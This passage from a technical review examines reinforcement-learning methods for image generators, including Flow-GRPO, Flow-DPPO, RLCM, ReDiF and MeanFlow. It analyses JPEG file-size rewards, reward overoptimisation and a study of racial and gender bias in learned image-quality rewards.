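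The pair of rewards does not detect loss of quality either. The code would pass even if the run rewarded for small files ended in blank rectangles and the run rewarded for large files ended in static. The two rewards also cannot show that a reward was a bad choice. The documentation for Flow-GRPO's code, as copied by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, lists JPEG compressibility among the supported rewards and describes it as measuring image size "as a proxy for quality". Training can succeed whether the reward favors small or large files, but the two cannot both be good proxies for quality, and pure static has a larger file than any good photograph.

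### From file size to following prompts

Wang and colleagues then trained on the prompt-following benchmark GenEval, which uses vision models to check the images. This run was larger and longer, and used 50,000 randomly generated prompts that did not overlap with the test set. They also trained a version in which the language model first reasons about the prompt and writes a more detailed one.

| GenEval category | Base model | After reinforcement learning | With prompt rewriting as well |
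|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Counting | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Colours | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Position | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Right colour on the right object | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Overall | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The rise from 0.69 to 0.80 is evidence that the generator follows its prompts, which file size could not show, because a generator that ignored its prompts would score close to zero on most of these categories. Learning under this single reward was also uneven, with counting improving by 0.18 and position by only 0.03. No one could have predicted this difference from the file-size runs, because neither counting nor position has a fixed relation to file size.

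Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the further rise to 0.85. Before that run, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 10,000 pictures with detailed captions so that it could use longer prompts. The base model also had an advantage on this benchmark because its training data included pictures that another generator, Flux, had made from GenEval prompts and that had passed GenEval's checks.

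Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GenEval leaves out much of what makes a picture good, such as scene geometry and fine detail, and they report no separate quality measurements for this run. The team's next system, PromptRL, addresses two failures that file size would also miss: a loss of variety among the pictures in a group, and a generator memorising the wording of its training prompts. Its documentation reports a GenEval score of 0.97 with prompt rewriting and 0.94 without.

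### Flow-DPPO and the limits of clipping

Several methods from 2026 learn faster than Flow-GRPO or stay closer to the original generator. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, trace part of the difficulty to the clipping rule that GRPO inherited from PPO. Write d for the distance and direction in which the mean of a step has moved since the program made the batch, σ for the spread of the step, and ε for the noise that the sampler drew. The ratio of new to old probability is then given by

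log ρ = ε·d/σ − ‖d‖²/(2σ²)

The second term is minus the KL divergence between the old and new versions of the step, which clipping should control. The first term is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ‖d‖/σ. At a divergence of 0.005, for example, the standard deviation is 0.1, or 20 times the divergence. About a third of draws would fall outside a clipping range of 10% either way, although the generator has changed by the same amount for all of them. Whether training ignores a step therefore depends mostly on the noise the sampler drew.

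The formula also explains why opposed runs can stop mirroring each other as early as the second update on the same batch. Reversing the first update replaces d with −d, which changes the sign of the random term but not of the divergence.

Flow-DPPO drops the clipping and computes the divergence directly, which takes almost no extra computation because each step is normally distributed with a known spread. It blocks an update only if the divergence is above a threshold and the update would move the generator further from its old version, so updates that move it back are always allowed. When Ping and colleagues blocked both kinds, training collapsed.

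They tested the method with GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval, as the only reward and alongside others. In the runs with several rewards, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started at 12.4 on GenEval2 and reached 39.9 with Flow-GRPO and 48.1 with Flow-DPPO. FLUX.2-klein started at 25.4 and reached 46.8 with Flow-GRPO and 57.7 with Flow-DPPO. With both models, Flow-DPPO ended closer to the reference model. A variant whose sampler replaces part of the existing noise instead of adding to it reached 51.6 on Stable Diffusion.

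The runs on GenEval2 alone show overoptimisation of a reward that does depend on the prompt. On unrelated prompts, three measures of picture quality and prompt match rose at first under every method, then fell as training continued. Flow-DPPO made the decline smaller but did not prevent it.

### Reinforce Adjoint Matching

Bergmeister and colleagues do without the noisy sampler. Their starting point is the exponentially reweighted optimum that a KL penalty produces. At that optimum, the reward has changed which finished pictures are likely, but the way in which noise degrades any given picture is the same as before. Training can therefore use the same recipe as ordinary flow matching: make a picture x₀ with any sampler, score it, mix it with fresh noise ε, and train the network to predict a corrected velocity. The correction is

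target = v_ref + A·(ε − x₀ − v_θ)

where v_ref is the reference model's velocity, v_θ is the current one and A is the advantage, times a constant that sets the strength of the reward. A good picture pulls the velocity towards itself and a bad one pushes it away. At the first update v_θ equals v_ref, and the target has the same form as the one that Fan, Wei and colleagues' adaptive penalty produces. The logic of the opposed pair carries over as well, because reversing A reverses the first update.

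Bergmeister and colleagues arrived at this simple rule by leaving out a term that penalizes departures from the reference model along the whole sampling path. Estimates of that term were too noisy or required too much computation for large image models. The result agrees with the true optimum when the reward is weak, but only in special cases when the reward is strong.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) matched Flow-GRPO's best score in about 50 times fewer updates on GenEval, 48 times fewer on legible text and 34 times fewer on PickScore. Each update also used slightly less compute. One reason for the speedup is that RAM mixes each picture with noise eight times, which gives more independent training examples than the successive steps of a single sampling run.

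Bergmeister and colleagues describe these results as free of reward hacking and visible loss of quality, but training for legible text lowered all five quality measures on unrelated prompts below those of the untrained model. The text score rose from 0.56 to 0.97, while ImageReward, a preference predictor and one of the five measures, fell from 0.82 to 0.44. Two competing methods scored much lower on ImageReward, at −0.85 and −0.97. Bergmeister and colleagues note that stopping earlier or using a weaker reward preserves more quality but gives a lower text score. Black and colleagues also stopped their file-size runs early.

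### Which rewards the faster methods have faced

*MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) needed only 100 updates to beat a Flow-GRPO model trained for about 4,000, with a PickScore of 23.70 against 23.52. The method tries small changes to each picture along the gradient of the reward and keeps a change only if the gain outweighs a penalty for the distance moved. It leaves alone the pictures that already score well in their group, which directly limits overoptimisation. Because the method needs a gradient, it cannot use true JPEG file size as a reward, but it could use a differentiable estimate.

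| Method | Adds noise during sampling | Needs a reward gradient | Rewards tested for text-to-image training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRL-Zero | Yes | No | File size in both directions; GenEval |
| Flow-DPPO | Yes | No | GenEval2, alone and with other rewards |
| RAM | No | No | GenEval; legible text; PickScore |
| MEND | No | Yes | PickScore; ImageReward; HPSv2.1; CLIPScore |

Flow-DPPO and RAM could both train on file size without modification, but neither team published such a run, so their advantage over Flow-GRPO has been shown only with rewards from trained vision models. The advantage may be different for file size, where almost every group of sampled images contains a usable difference in size. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of gradient-based methods, a method that did well on a preference reward did comparatively badly on JPEG error, which is a reason for caution. Two runs with opposed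 file-size rewards would need little compute compared with the published experiments, and would also check whether any of the gains come from drift that occurs under every reward.

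## Generators that need only one or a few steps, 2024 to 2026

DDPO generates each image in about fifty small steps and reinforces the random draws made along the way. Generating images this way usually takes most of the compute used in training, as Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *FewStepRL*. Newer generators need only one to eight large steps. They take much less compute to run, but they give a policy gradient fewer random draws to reinforce, and a one-step generator makes none after its initial noise. Three experiments with file-size rewards test whether reward training still works on such generators.

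### A consistency model as a short decision process

A consistency model is a network that takes a noisy picture and predicts the finished picture at the end of its sampling path in one step. Its ordinary training penalises any difference between the predictions from two neighbouring points on the same path. The network must also return its input unchanged at the lowest noise level, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by predicting the same picture everywhere.

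One jump from pure noise already gives a picture, but several jumps give a better one. After each prediction, the sampler adds noise back at a lower level than before and predicts again. If sₙ is the noise level at stage n, s_min the lowest level and z fresh random noise, the next noisy picture is

xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, sₙ, c) + √(sₙ₊₁² − s_min²)·z

*RL for Consistency Models* (Oertell, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this added noise to turn sampling into a decision process, a method called RLCM. As in DDPO, each action is the next noisy picture, drawn from a normal distribution with a known density, but here the mean is the network's prediction of the finished picture. The last step adds no noise and produces the picture that the program scores, so eight steps include seven random draws after the initial noise.

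The rest of RLCM closely follows DDPO, including the clipping range and the separate reward averages for each prompt. Oertell and colleagues considered a deterministic version, without the added noise, but found it unstable.

### RLCM compared with DDPO

For the comparison, Oertell and colleagues used DDPO to train Dreamshaper v7, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, and RLCM to train the consistency version of Dreamshaper v7. Both file-size tasks used Black and colleagues' 398 animals. Each method ran three times with different random seeds on four A6000 graphics cards. Under the published settings, each RLCM file-size run uses about 16,000 scored pictures.

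For the same number of scored pictures, RLCM reached a higher reward than DDPO when trained for small files, large files or aesthetic ratings. It did not beat DDPO on the fourth task, matching pictures to prompts, in which a vision-language model describes the picture and a program compares the description with the prompt. The consistency model started below the diffusion model on this task, and training only closed the gap.

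RLCM needed less computing time on all four tasks. The largest speed-up was 17-fold, on the aesthetic task, but Oertell and colleagues give no speed-up figure for file size. After training, RLCM made a picture in about a quarter of the time DDPO's generator took. Shorter chains save training time because the program runs the network fewer times to make a picture and then backpropagates through fewer steps.

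The comparison on file size has a flaw, which Oertell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The consistency model makes larger pictures by default, and they resized the pictures for the other two tasks but not for file size. If one generator made 768×768 pictures and the other 512×512, the larger picture would have 2.25 times as many blocks, so the same density of texture would give a file more than twice the size. The difference in picture size could account for RLCM's lead on large files.

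Higher resolution cannot explain RLCM's lead on small files, because extra pixels make files larger. With the code tables used earlier, a blank picture takes about 9.8 kB at 768×768 and 4.7 kB at 512×512. RLCM's win on compressibility is therefore more convincing than its win on incompressibility.

Neither run penalised the model for moving away from the original. Oertell and colleagues noticed artefacts in the compressibility pictures and strong similarities between outputs, and suggested a KL penalty as a remedy. They left out pictures from the end of both file-size runs as "relatively uninteresting". They also name solid colours and random noise as the highest-scoring pictures, so the runs probably ended close to the same extremes as DDPO's.

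### Adding file size to a distillation reward

RLCM starts with a generator that is already fast. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to make a slow generator fast, and added a file-size reward during the same training run.

Distillation trains a fast model, the student, to reproduce the output of a slow one, the teacher. In ReDiF, the teacher is Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps. The student is the same network with a small LoRA addition and fewer steps; the main text gives five, while the appendix on file size gives eight. Both make a picture from the same prompt and initial noise, and the reward R is the similarity between the two pictures' CLIP features. The student then learns by DDPO's clipped policy gradient.

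Tighkhorshid and colleagues added a preference as a second term:

R_total = R + γ·R_pref, with γ = 2

The compressibility preference is the familiar reward on a different scale:

R_jpeg = −(JPEG size in kB at quality 95) / 100

In a separate run, they rewarded sharpness, meaning edges that go from dark to light within very few pixels. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. For each pixel p, d(p) is the largest difference in brightness between p and any of its four direct neighbours, and r(p) is the range of brightness within the 5×5 square around p. The program counts p as an edge pixel if d(p) is at least 0.08 and r(p) at least 0.15, and as a sharp edge pixel if d(p) is also at least half of r(p). For a picture of N pixels with E edge pixels, S of them sharp, the reward is

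R_sharp = min(1, E/(0.01·N))·S/max(E, 1)

Suppose brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.7 across an edge. If the whole change happens between two neighbouring pixels, d and r are both 0.5 and the edge is sharp. If the change takes four equal steps, the pixel in the middle has d = 0.125 and r = 0.5, so it counts as an edge pixel but not a sharp one. Doubling the contrast of an edge doubles both d and r, so the test for sharpness depends on the edge's width, not its contrast.

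Like JPEG size, this score is built from counts and has no usable gradient, so DRaFT could not train on it.

### A sharpness score that rises without sharper edges

Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out a weakness in the ratio S/E. Training can raise it by removing soft edges instead of sharpening them.

A 512×512 picture with 10,000 edge pixels, 4,000 of them sharp, scores 0.4. If training flattens 5,000 of the soft edge pixels until they no longer count as edges, the score doubles to 4,000/5,000 = 0.8, although no edge has become sharper. The first factor in the formula protects against this only when edge pixels make up less than 1% of the picture, which here is about 2,600 pixels.

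The two preferences also conflict less than Tighkhorshid and colleagues intended. They designed them to encourage opposite behaviour, since compressibility rewards removing fine detail and sharpness rewards concentrating it into narrow edges. But flattening soft edges, a shortcut to a higher sharpness score, normally makes a JPEG smaller and so raises the compressibility reward too.

A picture can score near the top for both sharpness and small file size. One example is a picture of four upright grey bands, each 128 pixels wide and clearly different in brightness from the next. Its three boundaries contain 3,072 edge pixels, all of them sharp, so it gets the maximum sharpness score of 1. Every boundary also falls between two 8×8 blocks, so each block is a single shade and the file takes about 5 kB, barely more than a blank picture. No picture could score near the top on both rewards if one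 were the other with its sign reversed.

### What ReDiF's pictures can establish

The compressibility run removed fine detail and moved the pictures towards large, dark areas of almost constant colour. The sharpness run kept fine detail and made edges narrower. Tighkhorshid and colleagues show this for two prompts, with the random seed of each held fixed throughout training, and describe the evidence as qualitative. They give no file sizes, sharpness scores or quality measurements for these runs, so the amount of change and any loss of quality are unknown.

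The runs were very short. A ReDiF run on Stable Diffusion used 320 scored pictures, while the compressibility model that Black released was trained on 15,360. A visible effect after so few pictures suggests that the preference strongly influenced training.

That influence depends on how much each term varies within a batch, because the program adds the terms before normalising the total reward. Suppose file sizes in a batch have a spread of 20 kB and CLIP similarities a spread of 0.05. The compressibility term then has a spread of 2 × 20/100 = 0.4, eight times that of the similarity term, so it mostly determines which pictures training reinforces. Rewarding similarity to the teacher's picture should discourage blank pictures, which don't resemble the teacher's fox, but with these invented figures the effect would be weak.

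ReDiF's normalisation causes another difficulty for file size, because it compares pictures across the whole batch instead of separately for each prompt. Tighkhorshid and colleagues justify this by pointing out that each picture is scored against its own teacher picture, which is reasonable when the reward is similarity. File size has no such reference, so a picture's advantage partly reflects what its prompt asks for. DDPO avoids this problem by averaging rewards separately for each prompt. Subtracting the file size of the teacher's picture would probably fix most of the problem in ReDiF.

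ReDiF also gives evidence of how few steps a policy gradient can work with, though only for the similarity reward. On 64×64 pictures, students with one or two steps lost almost all variety. Eight steps gave the best results, and sixteen did worse within the same training budget. Tighkhorshid and colleagues attribute the failure at one or two steps to a lack of room for exploration, because any random change is either too small to matter or large enough to ruin the picture, and no later step can repair the damage.

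This may be right, but these students also had to learn a new task, turning noise into a picture in far fewer steps than before. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen to a generator that already works well in few steps.

### Moving a generator that has no intermediate steps

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, started with such a generator. Their model, MeanFlow, resembles a flow-matching model but learns the average velocity over a whole stretch of the path. With u for the average velocity from noise to picture, generation is a single subtraction:

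x₀ = ε − u(ε)

There are no intermediate pictures and no random draws after ε, so DDPO's step densities do not exist. Hwang and colleagues instead change the distribution of finished pictures a little at a time. In each round they take the current generator's distribution p_old and define a target in which high-reward pictures are more common:

p_target(x) = p_old(x)·exp(τ·r(x)) / Z

This is the same exponential reweighting as before, with τ for the strength of the reward. The new distribution p should minimise

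W₂²(p, p_old)/(2h) + KL(p ‖ p_target)

The first term uses the Wasserstein distance as a penalty on how far pictures move, and h sets how large a move each round allows. In the limit of very small steps towards a fixed target, the distribution follows a path called a Wasserstein gradient flow.

No program can compute either term directly for a large generator, so a second network, the discriminator v, helps to estimate them. It learns to give high values to pictures from the old generator, weighted by exp(τ·r), and low values to pictures from the generator in training. If it learned perfectly, its value for a picture would be log(p_target(x)/p(x)), up to a constant. A positive value means that the generator makes such pictures too rarely. Writing T(z) for the picture that the generator makes from noise z, the generator's loss is

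‖T(z) − T_old(z)‖²/(2h) − v(T(z))

The generator therefore receives a gradient for every pixel from the discriminator, and the program uses the JPEG file size only to weight finished pictures. *TDM-R1* (2026), a related method for few-step generators, trains a surrogate reward, a differentiable model that scores each step, to stand in for a reward that has no gradient. In both cases the true score influences the generator through a learned network, whose errors can mislead training.

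Hwang and colleagues say that their method reduces reward hacking and collapse by making small changes around the original generator. However, both p_old and the target change with the generator after every round. The loss has no term that refers to the original generator, so the changes can accumulate over repeated rounds, as in Fan and colleagues' analysis of repeated weighting. The convergence theorem that Hwang and colleagues cite assumes a fixed target with a single smooth peak, and they acknowledge that real targets generally lack this shape.

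They chose the moving target because it worked better in a test that rewarded pictures of dogs. With a fixed target, the reward rose more slowly, and picture quality fell sharply before partly recovering.

### Results on small pictures

The main measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a vision network extracts from generated and real pictures. Lower values mean a closer match. On CIFAR-10, the reward was file size in kilobytes and τ was 20. In the run that favored large files, an extra 0.1 kB therefore multiplied a picture's weight by e², or about 7.4.

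Hwang and colleagues compared their method with three others, which they adapted to one-step generators. In all three, the generator makes a group of pictures for each update. One method trains it to imitate only the best picture. Reward-weighted regression trains it to imitate all of them, weighted by reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it towards the best picture and away from the worst.

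| Method | File size, large files rewarded | FID | File size, small files rewarded | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.30 kB | 2.9 | 1.30 kB | 2.9 |
| Imitating the best picture | 0.96 kB | 109.8 | 0.89 kB | 163.4 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 0.92 kB | 162.1 | 0.86 kB | 175.1 |
| DPO | 1.36 kB | 17.5 | 1.28 kB | 60.3 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 1.62 kB | 55.9 | 0.95 kB | 161.9 |

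The two imitation methods produced the smallest files when the reward favoured small files, but they also made files smaller when it favoured large ones, so the first result alone does not show that they are the best methods. If the reward had an equal effect in both runs, imitation shrank files by about 0.4 kB whatever the reward was, and the reward itself changed their size by only about 0.03 kB in each direction. On the same assumption, the reward in Hwang and colleagues' method changed file size by about a third of a kilobyte in each direction, with almost no change common to both runs.

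Blurring is a likely cause of the drift. The imitation methods create variants of a picture by adding random noise, then train with a squared-error loss, which favours a blurred average of the variants.

The small files came at a very high cost. About 0.6 kB of each file is tables and headers, so Hwang and colleagues' method roughly halved the bytes that describe the picture, from 0.7 to 0.35 kB, while FID rose from 2.9 to 161.9. For large files, they also measured how the cost depends on τ:

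| τ | File size | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.29 kB | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.33 kB | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1.42 kB | 9.3 |
| 5 | 1.53 kB | 25.0 |
| 20 | 1.62 kB | 57.0 |

(The starting values differ slightly from those in the previous table because this test used 20,000 pictures instead of 50,000.)

Hwang and colleagues compare these figures with published results for a diffusion model with 20 steps. At about 1.4 kB, their generator had an FID of 9.3, while the diffusion model had 89.8 with q-learning, the better of two methods used on it. But the diffusion model started with smaller files, 1.10 kB, and a much worse FID, 29.9. Relative to each model's starting point, q-learning added 0.20 kB for a rise of 21 in FID, and Hwang and colleagues' method added 0.24 kB for the same rise. FID isn't a linear scale, so this comparison is rough, but most of the apparent advantage seems to come from the better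 starting model.

### Results on larger pictures

The method could also either increase or decrease file size for 256×256 images, using an ImageNet-trained generator that takes a category label instead of a prompt. In this experiment, Hwang and colleagues standardised the reward and compared their method only with DPO, the one alternative that had increased file size on CIFAR-10. They also used an aesthetic predictor, for which higher scores are better.

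| Reward and method | File size | FID | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0 kB | 3.4 | 4.67 |
| Large files, DPO | 37.9 kB | 32.9 | 4.25 |
| Large files, Hwang and colleagues | 46.7 kB | 27.6 | 4.92 |
| Small files, DPO | 18.0 kB | 45.2 | 4.32 |
| Small files, Hwang and colleagues | 19.2 kB | 38.9 | 4.55 |

When the goal was large files, the new method beat DPO on all three measures. When the goal was small files, DPO shrank them slightly more but worsened both quality measures more. In the example pictures, DPO covered the whole image with fine patterns in one run and flattened the background in the other, whereas Hwang and colleagues' method changed textures and kept the structure. Neither method came near the lower limit of about 1.6 kB, the file size of a blank picture with the same dimensions.

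In the run for large files, the aesthetic score improved but FID became eight times worse. FID does not separate damage from the intended increase in detail, because a set of unusually detailed pictures differs from ordinary photographs even if every picture is good. The aesthetic predictor is not a reliable measure of damage either, since it may simply give higher scores to rich texture.

### Why the results do not form a ranking

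The experiments with these three methods have little in common, but each method treats the reward as a black box, and each was reported to produce changes in the rewarded direction. None of the file-size runs penalised distance from the original generator's distribution, although ReDiF's similarity reward compared each picture with the teacher's.

| Experiment | Generator | Steps | Picture size | Evidence on file size |
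|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertell and colleagues | Consistency version of Dreamshaper v7 | 8 | Larger than DDPO's | Reward curves |
| Tighkhorshid and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 or 8 | 512×512 | Example pictures for two prompts |
| Hwang and colleagues | MeanFlow models without text prompts | 1 | 32×32 and 256×256 | Average sizes, with FID |

File sizes in kilobytes are not comparable across picture sizes. Percentage changes are also misleading, because every JPEG file includes roughly 0.6 kB of tables and headers. In the runs that rewarded large files, Hwang and colleagues' method raised average file size by 25% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on ImageNet. Without the tables and headers, the increases are about 46% and 52%, so most of the difference between the two results comes from the JPEG format.

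A fair ranking would need every method to train the same generator with the same reward. Lin and colleagues compared seven methods this way on a few-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using shared code to make and score the pictures. They also tested three training rules designed for many-step models without adapting them to large steps. All three reached a lower best score on GenEval2 than the adapted versions. The rewards covered legible text and a mixture of other qualities, but not file size.

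## A compression reward as the control in a study of bias, 2026

In April 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues used a compression reward as a control, whereas the experiments described so far aimed to change file size. They studied whether raising the learned rewards that many developers treat as measures of picture quality also changes the people in the pictures. If a prompt asks for a doctor and the generator draws a Black woman, an improved version of the picture should presumably still show a Black woman.

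Any reward is likely to cause some change, because altering a picture can alter the person in it. To estimate how much, the researchers needed a reward with no connection to people, so they modelled one on JPEG. Its formula was not derived from data, so it cannot have learned a preference for one group. They compared it with five learned rewards: the preference predictors PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, the CLIP score for matching the prompt, and an aesthetic predictor.

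### A soft count of fine detail

The optimisation method in this study needs a gradient, so the control could not be the true file size. The program converts the picture to greyscale by averaging the red, green and blue values of each pixel. It then cuts the picture into 8×8 blocks and applies JPEG's cosine transform to each. Of the 64 coefficients in a block, it keeps the 43 whose horizontal and vertical frequencies add up to 6 or more, which leaves out the block's average and the 20 coarsest patterns.

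The number of these coefficients that are too large for JPEG to round to zero would be a reasonable guide to file size. But a count, like file size itself, has no usable gradient, so the program gives each coefficient d a value between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−50·(|d| − 0.02)))

The value of s is 0.5 when |d| is 0.02 and almost 1 when |d| is 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the threshold of 0.02 is about 5 on the 0–255 scale, close to the point where JPEG at quality 95 begins to store the finest pattern. The score S is the average of s over the selected coefficients in the picture, and the reward is 1 − S.

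The table works this out for two invented blocks, one smooth and one busy.

| Size of coefficient | Value of s | Number in the smooth block | Number in the busy block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0 | 13 |
| **Average, S** | | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| **Reward, 1 − S** | | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The supplement describes s as approximately 0 below the threshold, but a coefficient of exactly zero still contributes 0.27, so a blank picture scores 0.73 instead of 1. This does little harm because optimisation depends on differences between rewards, not their absolute level.

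The curve is about 2,000 times steeper at 0.02 than at 0.2, so the reward gives a strong incentive to remove faint texture, such as skin pores or wisps of hair, and almost none to soften a hard edge. The reward has no direct term for skin tone because it excludes each block's average brightness. Darkening a picture still raises the reward indirectly, because halving every pixel value halves every coefficient.

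Abdel Magid and colleagues call this the "incompression" reward, although it favours pictures that compress well, as does the compressibility reward of Black and colleagues. The paper's main text describes the baseline as maximising high-frequency coefficients, but the supplement gives the formula above and describes it as penalising them. The discussion of results below is based on the assumption that the experiments used the formula. The uncertainty matters less because the study ran every reward in both directions.

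### Optimising the noise instead of the weights

The study left the generators' weights unchanged. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, had introduced a method that improves a single picture by adjusting the noise from which a one-step generator makes it. With G(ε, p) for the picture that the generator makes from noise ε and prompt p, each update is

ε ← ε + η·∇[ K(ε) + λ·R(G(ε, p), p) ]

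Here R is the reward, η sets the step size, and λ sets the weight and sign of the reward. The term K keeps the noise close to its usual length. With n numbers in ε,

K(ε) = (n − 1)·log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

which is largest when the length is √(n − 1), or about 128 for the 16,384 numbers that Stable Diffusion uses. K restricts only the length, so the noise can still turn in any direction, and the picture can change a great deal.

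Eyring and colleagues used 50 updates and combined four rewards, partly so that no single reward's quirks would dominate. Abdel Magid and colleagues used 100 updates and one reward at a time. This setup isolates the effect of each reward, but probably makes it larger than an ordinary user of ReNO would see. They ran the experiment on three one-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

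### Choosing the people and measuring the change

Each prompt named one of 15 occupations without stating race or gender, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators tend to draw a narrow range of people for such prompts, so the researchers had to search for noise that produced other groups. For each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, a separate generator made three reference pictures from a prompt that stated the race and gender. The search then adjusted the noise until the neutral prompt produced a picture similar to the references, as measured by CLIP.

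The search did not always succeed. Of the 1,800 starting pictures, the classifier labelled 1,114 White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and only 78 Latino. The prompts may not have been entirely neutral, since eight of the 15 descriptions have a slot for "her" or "his", as in "cooking in her kitchen". If the pronoun stayed in during optimisation, it would have helped to keep gender from changing under every reward.

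The classifier used the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender. It averaged the portraits' CLIP features for each of eight groups, then assigned every generated picture to the group with the most similar average, both before and after optimisation. These assignments measure resemblance in CLIP features, because a synthetic person has no race or gender to report.

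### Results for the learned rewards and the control

Abdel Magid and colleagues published the changes as percentages for each starting group. The table combines the three non-White groups using the published group sizes.

| Reward | Non-White pictures labelled White afterwards | White pictures labelled as another group afterwards | Total labelled White, out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | – | – | 1,114 |
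| HPS | 88% | 1% | 1,707 |
| ImageReward | 79% | 3% | 1,621 |
| CLIP | 35% | 13% | 1,203 |
| Compression control | 14% | 10% | 1,102 |
| PickScore | 15% | 22% | 974 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 12% | 36% | 788 |

HPS and ImageReward moved most non-White pictures to the White group. The control changed the race label of 12% of all pictures, but 96 changes were towards White and 108 were away from it, so the White group shrank by only 12 pictures. With the sign reversed, the control changed 7% of the labels and left 1,116 pictures in the White group.

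PickScore moved pictures from non-White groups to the White group about as often as the control did, so that figure alone is not evidence of a preference for White people. However, PickScore moved 179 pictures from the White group to the Black group, compared with about 26 under the control. The paper's text discusses the averages for HPS, ImageReward and CLIP, but the control's results appear only in the heat maps.

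For gender, the control was less even-handed:

| Reward | Women labelled as men afterwards | Men labelled as women afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| CLIP | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| HPS | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| Compression control | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 8.3% | 6.4% |

The control changed about 77 pictures from female to male and 29 from male to female. The effect is small compared with ImageReward's, but too lopsided to look like random change. With the sign of the reward reversed, the figures were 34 and 23. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that long hair, jewellery and patterned clothing have a lot of fine detail, so removing detail makes a woman look more like the average man in the database.

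A separate experiment measured sexualised content, using full-body prompts that did state gender and often race. With PickScore as the reward, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. For this experiment, the paper plots the control next to the learned rewards but gives no numbers for it.

### Whether the control leaves people unchanged

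A formula that contains nothing about people can still affect groups differently. Smoothing may remove more of the features that distinguish one group. A classifier may also make more mistakes on smoothed pictures of that group, even if the person looks the same.

Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, found evidence of both effects in neural networks that compress photographs of faces. When they only blurred the original photographs, a skin-type classifier moved more than 30% of African faces to types that are rare in that group, compared with at most 6% for other groups. Human annotators also became 32% less accurate at identifying the skin type of African faces after heavy neural compression, and tended to see them as lighter. Standard measures of pixel error barely revealed the problem because they were nearly the same for every group.

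JPEG compression itself can reduce the accuracy of face recognition more for some skin types than for others. In *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could tell if two photographs showed the same person. At quality 5, an extreme setting, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 60.3% for the second-darkest of six skin types and from 92.9% to 72.4% for the lightest. Part of the loss came from JPEG's reduced colour resolution, which does not apply to the grey-scale control.

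The control's results only partly fit the idea that smoothing mainly made faces look lighter to the classifier, which should have moved people towards the White group. When the reward favoured smoothness, 14% of non-White pictures became White, compared with 9% when it favoured detail. But the share of White pictures that left the group was also higher under smoothing, at 10% compared with 5%, so smoothing seems to have made the labels less stable in both directions. The largest difference was for Latino pictures, a small group, of which 26 became White under smoothing and 10 under the reverse.

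The study cannot tell whether the person in a picture changed or only the classifier's reading of that person. Blurring the starting pictures and classifying them again would have given an estimate of how much of the change came from the classifier, and human annotators could have checked a sample. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried classifying skin tone but found it too sensitive to lighting and shading. They also acknowledge that the control may have biases of its own.

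The second half of the study scored matched pictures of people who differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest", which supports the optimisation results. The comparison did not include the control. Computing the soft count for the same pictures would have taken very little work and shown directly whether it favours any group.

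It is also unclear whether the control affected the images as strongly as the learned rewards did. The rewards have different scales, and the study multiplied HPS by 5, PickScore by 0.05 and the control by 1. The study did not report how far each reward moved the noise or how much of the picture changed. A reward that hardly altered the picture would leave most people in the images unchanged even if it was not neutral.

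The finding about HPS and ImageReward doesn't depend on this, because reversing each reward gives a comparison at a similar scale. With the sign reversed, the share of non-White pictures that became White fell from 88% to 24% for HPS and from 79% to 26% for ImageReward. Opposed file-size rewards had been used to check training code, but here the reversal helps to separate the effect of what a reward favours from the general disturbance that optimisation causes. Both reversed figures are still above the control's, which suggests that these learned rewards disturbed the pictures more than the control did, whichever sign they had.

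### Other choices of control

The best control depends on the question. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, studied what human preference data adds to a reward, using CLIP and the aesthetic predictor as controls. They edited one facial attribute at a time and found that attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of five preference models, but for neither control. These controls suit that question, but the race results above make them poor candidates for a reward that is neutral about people.

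Mannering and colleagues also ran ReNO with a version of HPS on 300 pictures of faces. The gender label changed from male to female in 61 pictures and from female to male in 3. In the occupation study, HPS moved slightly more women to the male group than men to the female group. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, so the direction of a gender shift under HPS evidently depends on the set-up.

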